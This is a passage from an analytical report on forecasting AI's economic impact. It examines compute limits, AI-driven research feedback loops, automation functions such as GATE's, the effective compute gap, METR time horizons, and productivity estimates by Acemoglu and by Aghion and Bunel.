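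Heat sets a much more distant limit. GATE caps usable compute at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, the amount that the most efficient chips of the current type could perform with 1 per cent of the energy that the Earth radiates. Growing 3.3x a year from GATE's starting stock, compute would reach this cap in about twenty years. If AI could use only as much energy as the world consumes today, and chips ended up at the low end of the efficiency estimates, compute would reach the resulting lower limit in about thirteen years.

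Electricity supply and local politics could slow growth sooner. Dean projects that AI data centres will need 62 gigawatts in 2027, up from 9 in 2024, even as the power needed per unit of compute falls by almost half. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. GATE has no separate term for electricity or permits, so a forecaster can represent such delays only roughly, by raising the cost of fast expansion.

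### When AI does the research

GATE measures research input in dollars, so AI speeds up research only by increasing the money available for it. The Full Takeoff Model lets AI take over research tasks directly as it improves. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives separate production functions for goods, hardware research and software research, and each uses effective compute as well as labour and capital.

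Davidson's trend calculation gave eight years for a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. When he replaced it with a more careful model of human research and investment, the increase took about twelve years. When he also let AI automate part of the research and the rest of the economy, it took about five.

Whether AI research can keep accelerating without more people or chips depends on whether research labour grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of progress. Suppose AI can fully replace researchers, and the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. When efficiency doubles, research labour doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by $2^{\lambda}$. But further progress becomes harder, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{-\phi}$. Growth accelerates if $\lambda > \phi$, that is, if the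 returns to research, $\lambda/\phi$, exceed one.

The labour value of λ, 0.4, applies here because the extra AI researchers add directly to labour. With φ at 0.32, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 6 per cent, so progress accelerates slowly. Progress would slow down instead if λ were below 0.32, and the Stockfish estimate is not precise enough to rule that out.

The calculation also assumes that having more AI researchers is equivalent to having better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. Its model separates the share of research tasks AI can perform from the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute. A more efficient algorithm can increase the number of AI researchers without enabling them to do tasks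 that AI couldn't already do.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

AI research also needs compute to test ideas, and more researchers may not help if they have to wait for chips. If experiments account for a third of research input and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is one, doubling the number of researchers multiplies growth by $2^{0.27}$. This boost is smaller than the slowdown from harder problems, so growth falls by about 4 per cent with each doubling of efficiency. If researchers cannot replace experiments at all, growth falls by a fifth with each doubling.

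Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the companies increased their compute per employee so much that the estimate was 2.58. An elasticity this high means that researchers can easily replace compute, for example by designing better experiments.

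However, experiments at close to the scale of the largest models became more expensive as those models grew, even though each FLOP became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this size instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Researchers and experiments would then be almost perfect complements. Algorithmic progress could accelerate without more chips only if it got easier as it advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If it did, human researchers could produce the acceleration without AI.

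The data do not show which of the two results is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of possible frontier-scale experiments constant, which is a serious weakness in an estimate of how companies adjust that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs.

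### Are the feedback loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to specify exactly how researchers, AI and experiments combine. They derive a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute:

returns to research × research gain per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

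They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. For the returns to research, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of about one. Historical data suggest that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points to the index. The condition then holds if one extra point raises research productivity by at least

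$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 15\%$$

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a survey of Anthropic's engineers, who reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's best models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, but meeting the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although the loops appear to be getting stronger.

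The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grew 10x a year while research inputs still tripled, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. A rate of 6x a year would put the threshold at about 9 per cent, almost equal to the estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, which evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, and even a twofold gain comes to only 4 per cent a point. Engineers' time is also only one input to research. The evidence favours the view that the threshold has not been reached, but not by a wide margin.

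Other figures from the laboratories seem to point to a much larger effect. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also found that Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, made better research decisions than people in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

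None of these measures how much faster algorithms improve. Eight times as much code can contain far fewer than eight times as many useful ideas. The comparison of research decisions covers only part of the work. OpenAI's share must have started at 1 per cent or less to grow 100-fold. The additional compute is also a research cost as well as a sign of usefulness. If research inputs rise this quickly and algorithms do not improve faster, the returns to research are lower than the calculation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish more informative data, including their spending on each research input and the training compute of recent models.

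A period of rapid progress would not show that the feedback from AI self-improvement is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that more productive research can speed up progress without making the feedback self-amplifying. Improvements shared between organisations can also make the whole field self-amplifying when no single organisation is.

Even an acceleration that meets the condition may not last. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that part free, the total cost would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and they describe the likely outcome as a series of growth spurts. The dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found could also stop progress.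 In an extreme version, capability equals

$$\min(A, T) \times T$$

where *A* is algorithmic quality and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 10, capability reaches 100 when *A* reaches 10 and does not rise any further, however good the algorithms become.

More money for chips could remove some of these limits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation of other sectors lead to a singularity (growth without limit in finite time) within six years. This is compatible with the finding that today's loops are too weak, because the simulation starts from a degree of automation that no laboratory has reported. Forethought's *Once AI research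 is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives judgement-based estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production.

Algorithmic progress can speed up without AI improving equally fast at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. Laboratories can check automatically whether a program runs faster, but many jobs have no such quick test and little training data. AI could therefore become much better at optimising its own training while the range of work it can do in the rest of the economy grows slowly.

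## Converting effective compute into tasks AI can perform

Nobody has directly measured how the range of tasks AI can perform grows with effective compute, and this step has less evidence behind it than any other in the forecast. Forecasters assume a simple curve, called an automation function, and choose its parameters from indirect evidence. For the same projection of compute, one reasonable curve implies full automation within a decade, while another implies that the last tasks are never automated.

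### GATE's automation function

*GATE* starts with a small share of tasks that AI can already perform. The share stays constant until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase until it reaches 100 per cent:

$$f(C)=\begin{cases} f_0 & \text{if } C \le T/10^{\Delta}\\[4pt] f_0+(1-f_0)\,\dfrac{\log_{10}C-\log_{10}T+\Delta}{\Delta} & \text{if } T/10^{\Delta}<C\le T\\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } C>T\end{cases}$$

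*C* is the effective compute of the largest training run, including the boost from extra inference. $f_0$ is the starting share, and *T* is the effective compute at which AI can perform every task. Δ is the effective compute gap in orders of magnitude, so the threshold is $T/10^{\Delta}$.

By default, $f_0$ is 10 per cent and *T* is 10^36.5 FLOP. GATE sets the gap at 0.55 of the distance between the largest run at the start of 2025, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *T*. That distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude, so the gap is 5.9. (One heading in the appendix has 0.52, but the calculation below it gives 0.55.) The threshold is then about 10^30.6 FLOP, and each tenfold increase above it adds 15 percentage points. At 10³³ effective FLOP, AI can perform 47 per cent of tasks.

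Extra inference compute lets AI reach these levels sooner. GATE allows up to 100,000 times the minimum inference compute, which at its default exchange rate is equivalent to a training run 316 times larger. Suppose the effective compute of the largest run grows 15x a year, combining 5x growth in physical compute with the older estimate of 3x for algorithms. With maximum inference, AI would reach the threshold around the start of 2027, perform about 63 per cent of tasks by the start of 2030, and perform all of them in early 2032.

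These dates depend on three weakly supported numbers. The 10 per cent starting share is based partly on global spending on computing, which reached about 0.1 per cent of output by the 2000s, and partly on an estimate of how much automation changed the content of work between 1987 and 2017. The share therefore reflects older software more than language models. Davidson inferred from the size of the AI market in 2023 that AI could readily automate less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks.

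GATE takes *T* from Cotra's biological anchors and allows a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The base years appear not to match. Cotra's requirement refers to 2020 algorithms, while GATE sets algorithmic efficiency to one at the start of 2025, and its explanation of *T* includes no conversion. If algorithms improved 3x a year in between, *T* should be about 240 times lower. With effective compute growing 15x a year, that would bring full automation two years closer.

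A more serious problem is that the threshold was derived from an expected date by assuming a particular rate of compute growth. GATE cites studies suggesting that AI could automate a substantial amount of work over the next decade. It assumes that compute will grow by five orders of magnitude in that time, reaching 10^30.5 FLOP, and derives the gap from that figure. But effective compute growing 15x a year would increase by the same amount in about four years, even without extra inference. A forecaster who applies this faster rate to GATE's threshold therefore gets an earlier date than the studies supported.

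### The effective compute gap

Davidson introduced the gap to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to perform all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could make the change within a year. Automating the first 20 per cent would add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. He calls the choice of 20 per cent fairly arbitrary.

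His best guess is that full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and that the first 20 per cent requires 10³², a gap of 10,000x. He considers anything from about 10x to 100 million x plausible. Several rough arguments led him to this range:

- **An upper bound.** The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the gap had to be smaller than 11.5 orders of magnitude. (Davidson's text gives 7.5 here, apparently by mistake.) He also judged that a run of 10²⁷ would not be enough for 20 per cent of tasks, which lowers the bound to 9.
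- **Language models.** GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about five orders of magnitude. Language models also seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with four orders of magnitude less compute than others, and jobs vary more than benchmarks do.
- **Brains.** People with 10 per cent larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher. Davidson extrapolates "heroically" to 120 points for a brain ten times larger. If a model ten times larger needs 100 times the training compute, the gap is only two orders of magnitude.
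- **Practical obstacles.** Automating part of a job often means reorganising the rest. If that is difficult, AI may need to be almost capable of the whole job before anyone uses it for a part, and the gap shrinks.
- **Long tasks.** If AI can learn 20 per cent of tasks from problems that take seconds but needs month-long problems to learn the rest, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude.

The 10,000x figure rests on a judgement about how to weigh these arguments. The comparison with brains is particularly weak, as Davidson recognises, because AI can be far better than people at some tasks while failing at others. Such uneven abilities would widen the gap.

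The time it takes to cross the gap is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of yearly growth. For 10,000x at 15x a year, this is

$$\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{\ln 15} \approx 3.4 \text{ years}$$

The table repeats the calculation for other gaps and growth rates. Growth of 5x a year comes from physical compute alone, while growth of 30x a year also includes a 6x annual improvement in algorithms.

| Effective compute gap | 5x a year | 15x a year | 30x a year |
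|---|---|---|---|
| 10x (low end of Davidson's range) | 1.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 10,000x (Davidson's best guess) | 5.7 years | 3.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 870,000x (GATE's default) | 8.5 years | 5.1 years | 4.0 years |
| 100 million x (high end of Davidson's range) | 11.4 years | 6.8 years | 5.4 years |

If the gap is the size of Davidson's best guess, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress from 3x to 6x a year shortens the transition by about eight months. If effective compute grows 15x a year, moving from the low end of his range for the gap to the high end lengthens the transition by six years. The length of the transition therefore depends more on the size of the gap than on the disputed estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

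If *T* is fixed, a wider gap can bring full automation sooner, because AI becomes useful at a lower level of compute and may then speed up research and raise investment. In Davidson's model, the transition is slower when the gap is wide, but it ends earlier.

Both models also assume that abilities improve continuously as compute grows. Davidson puts the chance of a large jump, worth more than ten years of earlier progress, near the human range at about 6 per cent. AI could then cross even a wide gap almost at once.

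### From capability to digital workers

Once AI can perform task *i*, GATE calculates the number of digital workers available for it as

$$N_i=\frac{C_i}{R_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the inference compute assigned to the task each year and $R_i$ is the amount each digital worker needs. The index *i* runs from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest. With default values,

$$R_i=\max\left(1,\frac{C_i^{*}}{C_T}\right)^{2}\times 10^{15+9i}$$

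Here $C_i^{*}$ is the training run that would make the task possible without extra inference, and $C_T$ is the largest run so far. The second factor is the minimum compute needed to perform the task. Its lower end is about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a year, which a small 1990s optical character recognition network that read 20 characters a second would use. Its upper end is based on an estimate of the human brain's computation, about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, which GATE raises to 10²⁴ because AI is expected to be less efficient. Values between the two ends are interpolated.

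The table shows what 10²⁷ FLOP a year, a tenth of GATE's starting stock, could do if AI had enough training for each task. Chip costs are based on GATE's price of one dollar for 10¹⁸ FLOP a year.

| Task | FLOP a year per digital worker | Cost of chips per digital worker | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest (*i* = 0) | 10¹⁵ | $0.001 | 1 trillion |
| Middle (*i* = 0.5) | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | $32 | 32 million |
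| Hardest (*i* = 1) | 10²⁴ | $1 million | 1,000 |

If the largest training run is ten times too small for the middle task, each digital worker needs 100 times as much inference, and the number of digital workers falls from 32 million to about 320,000. At the maximum of 100,000 times the usual inference, a single digital worker on the hardest task would need ten times GATE's starting stock of compute. With extra inference, AI can therefore demonstrate an ability years before there is enough compute to use it widely.

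Compute for inference should be much less scarce by the time a developer can afford a training run near *T*. Davidson assumes that one digital worker able to do any cognitive task needs 10¹⁶ FLOP a second with 2020 algorithms, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP a year, which is close to GATE's figure for the hardest task. In his best-guess scenario, the world could run about ten trillion digital workers when the first such system is trained, and a shortage of inference compute rarely holds back automation. That result depends on a very large *T*. If a much smaller training run were enough to reach full capability, there would be far fewer digital workers at first.

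### Does task complexity have an upper limit?

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by compute, which leads to a more general function. Φ(*I*) is the share of tasks with complexity up to *I*, so AI can perform that share when the current frontier is *I*. GATE's function is a special case in which the tasks not yet automated at the start are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between the threshold and *T*.

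GATE assumes that no task is more complex than *T*, though its formula partly obscures this. Korinek and Suh defend an upper limit by arguing that the human brain has finite computing power, so no human task can require infinite computation. They also consider distributions of task complexity with an infinite tail, under which some work always remains for people. The tail can also represent tasks that society chooses to reserve for people, such as some of the work of priests and judges.

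The numbers in the table are only illustrative. Both cases begin with 10 per cent of tasks automated. In the bounded case, each tenfold increase in compute automates another 15 per cent of all tasks, so six such increases automate them all. In the unbounded case, each tenfold increase automates a sixth of the remaining tasks, which corresponds to a Pareto distribution.

| Growth in effective compute past the threshold | Bounded complexity | Unbounded complexity |
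|---|---|---|
| 10x | 25% | 25% |
| 100x | 40% | 38% |
| 1,000x | 55% | 48% |
| 1 million x | 100% | 70% |
| 1 trillion x | 100% | 90% |

After a hundredfold increase in effective compute, the two curves differ by less than any plausible error in measuring the share of tasks AI can perform. Early data on automation could therefore fit both curves, even though only one ever leads to full automation.

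Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios with sharply different economic results. Tasks are complements in all four. In the business-as-usual scenario, the distribution of task complexity has an infinite tail, and output and wages rise forever at about the pace of advanced countries over the past century. In two other scenarios, complexity is bounded and full automation arrives within twenty years and five years, a range they take from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Growth in these two scenarios is about ten times faster than in business as usual, especially in the five-year one. In the twenty-year scenario, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the simulations.

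Wages can collapse before all tasks are automated, because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. While labour is scarce relative to capital, automation raises productivity and wages. Once there are enough workers for the remaining tasks, additional workers must do tasks that machines can also do, and the wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. Investment in capital can raise wages again by making labour scarce. In Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of cognitive work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, recover once enough capital has accumulated, and then grow with output. Even if the tail of harder tasks is infinite, it protects wages only if it is thick enough.

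### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI has estimated the compute needed for transformative AI without using the brain as a guide. Its Direct Approach, introduced in 2023, uses the scaling law for a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word):

$$L = E + \frac{306}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, and *E* is the unpredictability of human writing that no model can remove. As the loss approaches *E*, a judge has to read more text to tell the model from a person. The method estimates the compute at which a human judge would need to read roughly 5,600 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper. Epoch AI reasons that AI able to produce scientific work indistinguishable from a person's would probably transform the economy.

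People are much worse at this judgement than an ideal statistical test. In an internal poll, Epoch AI's staff put the difference at a factor of about 53, so a paper that just suffices for a human judge corresponds to about 105 tokens for the ideal one. If the ideal judge wants odds of ten to one, the loss has to come within

$$\frac{\ln 10}{105} \approx 0.022$$

of *E*. With the usual approximation that training takes 6*ND* FLOP, the cheapest model that achieves this needs about 10³⁰ FLOP with the algorithms of 2023.

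The answer is extremely sensitive to its inputs. Because the exponents in the scaling law are small, requiring ten times as much text, or making human judges ten times better relative to the ideal test, raises the compute about three-million-fold. Yet Epoch AI gives an 80 per cent interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the amount of text, and calls the factor for human judges perhaps the most subjective number in the model. Also, the scaling law describes internet text, which may behave differently from scientific work.

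Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound and lowers its estimates, since developers may find a way to achieve good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people. Combined with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, the model gives a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050. Epoch AI presents these figures to illustrate what extrapolation implies, not as its authors' overall view. The method can supply a value for *T*, but not an estimate of how many tasks AI can perform before reaching it.

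### Time horizons

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete at a given success rate. METR found, mostly on software tasks, that the horizon at 50 per cent success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) relates this trend to compute in three steps.

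They start by assuming that the horizon *Y* depends on effective training compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *C*. They then let algorithms improve through experiments, using the semi-endogenous research equation with experimental compute as the only input. When that compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency soon grows λ/φ times as fast. Finally, they assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute. Together these steps give

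$$g_Y=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\right)g_R$$

where $g_Y$ is the growth rate of the horizon, $g_R$ is the growth rate of research compute, and γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1 per cent more effective training compute. Both growth rates were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, so γ must also have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

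The assumption about experiments rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research keep accelerating progress without more chips. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differed on this point. Whitfill and colleagues find that halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45 per cent, instead of 50, when human researchers are included as a partial substitute for compute. AI that could replace many researchers would weaken the relation between compute growth and horizon growth much more.

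Because two exponential trends over the same years cannot establish that one causes the other, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95 per cent after an adjustment for how efficiently each model divided its compute between model size and training data. The horizon rose less than expected for the largest models. The researchers do not consider two families decisive evidence.

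The estimate of γ is about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. At 15x annual growth in effective compute, the horizon would double about every 6.8 months, close to METR's trend. If the estimate is right, doubling every four months would require effective compute to grow almost 100-fold a year. A lasting acceleration of that size would mean either that algorithms are improving much faster than most estimates suggest or that horizons now respond more strongly to compute.

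Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then used the company's reported spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent success seven years later than the old trend implies. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute diminish at the highest levels, as results from the largest models suggest, even a one-week horizon at 50 per cent success arrives seven years late instead of two.

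To use this forecast in an economic model, a forecaster still has to convert horizons into a share of tasks. With γ at 0.45, crossing Davidson's gap of 10,000x would lengthen the horizon about 65-fold, for example from half a working day to more than six working weeks. Whether this would raise the share of tasks AI can perform from 20 to 100 per cent depends on how long real tasks are and whether their length makes them hard.

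### Evidence from real work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on that point in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's occupational database and asked people with experience of the work to rate the results. The raters thought a manager would accept 60 per cent of the outputs without edits. They judged 50 per cent to be of average-worker quality or better and 27 per cent to be of superior quality.

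Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate only slightly, from 60 per cent to about 53 per cent. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimate from METR's data, it would fall to about 34 per cent. They consider several explanations for the difference, including errors in reported task lengths, and think the most likely one is that METR's research and software tasks have more clearly right and wrong answers than ordinary office work.

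The time horizon is a misleading measure of progress when success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, because a small improvement in success rates then lengthens the horizon a lot. Mertens and colleagues find that the horizon, meaning the task length at a fixed success rate, doubled every 2.7 months, much faster than METR's long-run trend. But success on tasks of any given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. They therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

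These results fit poorly with a function that adds tasks one after another. Mertens and colleagues find partial success in almost all types of work, with average rates between 50 per cent for legal work and 69 per cent for installation, maintenance and repair. They also find gradual progress from mid-2024 to late 2025, a period in which GATE's default function adds no new tasks. The flat section of GATE's function could still be right if employers need much higher reliability, since AI might then improve for years before it could replace any workers.

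The survey results can be used to roughly check the size of the gap. Frontier models succeeded on about 67 per cent of the shortest tasks and 44 per cent of the longest. If success rates rise by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, the longest tasks would reach the shortest tasks' current rate in two or three years. Effective compute would grow by about three orders of magnitude in that time, at 15x a year. If only length made tasks hard, nearly all text-based tasks would pass a given standard of reliability within those three orders of magnitude. Other differences between tasks must widen the gap, so three is closer to a minimum, and Davidson's estimate of four is plausible for text-based work.

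Extending this to the rest of the economy is much harder. Mertens and colleagues included only tasks on which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would save at least 10 per cent of the time. The prompts contained all the necessary information, and answers could be at most 700 words long. A real job often requires finding that information, using several programs and dealing with other people over days or weeks. Their projection that AI will complete 88 to 97 per cent of such tasks to a minimal standard by 2030 therefore does not mean that AI will be able to do most jobs. They also call the projection an upper bound, because it assumes that recent progress continues.

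Their data give reason to doubt that effective compute alone determines the share of tasks AI can automate. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, while larger models beat smaller ones from the same period mainly on short tasks. This evidence is limited because parameter count is an imperfect proxy for training compute, and newer models often had more compute as well. But if extra scale and better methods help with different tasks, the automated share depends on how developers achieved a given level of effective compute, so it can't be calculated exactly from that level alone.

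Physical work may need its own curve. Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP refers only to cognitive tasks, which he defines to include the thinking parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber's processing of what he sees. GATE applies a similar figure to all labour without separating out manual work, which amounts to assuming that enough training compute also solves robotics. Korinek and Suh argue that computation is a major obstacle to physical automation too, since walking over rough ground requires a great deal of it. However, robots also have to be built, and their training data cannot simply be collected from the internet.

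Another difficulty is that GATE keeps the set of tasks fixed, so it leaves out new ones. Korinek and Suh respond to this objection that new jobs recombine old elements. Prompt engineering, for example, involves defining a goal, writing, reading and evaluating, all of which people did before language models existed. This argument is persuasive if AI that can perform each element can also combine them over a long project. But if combining them is the hard part, new jobs could keep providing work that AI cannot do.

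Profit may also affect the order in which tasks are automated. In GATE's function and in Korinek and Suh's model, that order depends only on compute requirements. But developers can choose which data to collect and which skills to train, and they have good reason to start with expensive work such as programming. AI might then be able to perform 20 per cent of tasks by value well before it can perform 20 per cent by number. None of these models includes this effect, and how much it would change the curve is unknown.

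Better calibration would require testing families of models that share algorithms but differ in training compute on a representative sample of work. Whitfill and colleagues tested such families on benchmarks, while Mertens and colleagues used realistic tasks but mixed models from many developers. Combining the two designs would show whether success rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, and repeating the same tasks each year would show whether performance on the hardest ones improves at all. Researchers would also need to weight tasks by wages, include physical work and specify the reliability employers require in each job. Recording the inference compute used to produce each acceptable result would replace GATE's interpolation between character recognition and the human brain with measurements.

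## Converting automated tasks into output

Forecasting output takes more than knowing the share of tasks AI can perform. If AI helps with half of all tasks, output could be 7 per cent higher or three times as high, depending on how cheaply AI does the work, how tasks combine and what displaced workers do next.

Forecasters convert automated tasks into output in two main ways. One is to multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving. The other is to put people and digital workers into a production function in which tasks are complements. The two methods give almost the same result for small changes, so most of the difference between low and high forecasts comes from the inputs.

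### Multiplying the share by the saving

The first procedure uses a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. When some tasks become more productive, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by each task's gain multiplied by its share of GDP:

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i s_i\,\Delta \ln a_i$$

Here $s_i$ is task *i*'s share of GDP and $a_i$ is its productivity. A 10 per cent productivity gain in tasks that make up 5 per cent of GDP adds about 0.5 per cent to GDP. The share is the weight because firms in a competitive market buy each task until a little more of it is worth roughly its price.

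Acemoglu splits the calculation into four factors: the share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI, the fraction of those tasks where AI is profitable, the saving in labour costs, and labour's share of the value those tasks produce. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses the same formula and gets a result ten times as large. The comparison below comes from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

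| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Fraction of those tasks in which AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The largest difference is in exposure. Acemoglu's 20 per cent comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged task by task whether a language model could save a lot of time. Aghion and Bunel prefer an estimate by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which starts from the abilities a job requires and finds about 60 per cent of US tasks exposed. Aghion and Bunel assume that the exposed share of GDP is similar. Another study based on tasks found 18.5 per cent for advanced countries, so the threefold gap seems to come mainly from whether a study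 assesses tasks or abilities.

The second input is the only one that depends on the price of computing. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that, at current costs, US firms would find AI worthwhile in 23 per cent of the tasks that computer vision could do. Acemoglu keeps this figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes that costs will not fall. If costs fall 22 per cent a year, as the price of computation recently has, AI becomes profitable in about half of the exposed tasks within ten years, or in about 80 per cent if costs fall 50 per cent a year.

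A forecaster starting from effective compute would expect an even faster fall. If algorithms also improve 3x a year, the computing cost of a given task falls by about three quarters annually. However, computing is only part of the cost of adopting AI. Aghion and Bunel expect that firms will need to make new investments and reorganise work, as they did with electricity, which took about thirty years to raise productivity.

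Acemoglu estimates the saving in labour costs at 27 per cent, the average of the gains in two experiments, one with writing tasks (40 per cent) and one in customer service (14 per cent). Aghion and Bunel's average is 40 per cent because they add a study of programmers (56 per cent) and use a later customer-service figure of about 25 per cent. According to Aghion and Bunel, Acemoglu left out the programming study because its task was too narrow.

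Both calculations treat a productivity gain as an equal cost saving, but a worker who gets 40 per cent more done costs only 29 per cent less per unit of work. Using the logarithm of the gain, 34 per cent, as the theorem requires, would lower Aghion and Bunel's estimate from 0.68 to about 0.58 percentage points a year.

The formula gives 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year with the lowest and highest values that Aghion and Bunel consider plausible, so Acemoglu's forecast is at the bottom of their range. They also check their figure by comparing AI with earlier technologies. AI would add 1.3 points a year if it gave a boost like that of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if the boost were like that of information technology in the United States around 2000. Their figure therefore looks reasonable if AI turns out to be an ordinary technological revolution, but the comparison can't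 show whether it will.

### Why the formula fails for large changes

Hulten's theorem uses the shares of GDP from before the change. When tasks are complements and some of them become much cheaper, the economy spends a smaller share of its income on them, so further savings matter less. For two groups of tasks, the effect on output is

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left[s\,k^{\rho} + (1-s)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

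where *s* is the initial share of the tasks that improve, *k* is the factor by which their productivity rises, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The substitution parameter ρ is negative when tasks are complements, and a more negative value means that tasks replace one another less easily.

The table applies this to a third of the economy, with everything else unchanged. The second column keeps the share at one third throughout.

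| Productivity of the improved third | Gain in output, share fixed | Gain, σ = 0.5 | Gain, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 3.2% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 2 times as high | 26% | 20% | 14% |
| 10 times as high | 115% | 43% | 19% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 50% | 19% |

The choice of method makes almost no difference for a gain of 10 per cent, but for a tenfold gain the theorem overstates the effect on output by a factor of about six if σ is 0.3.

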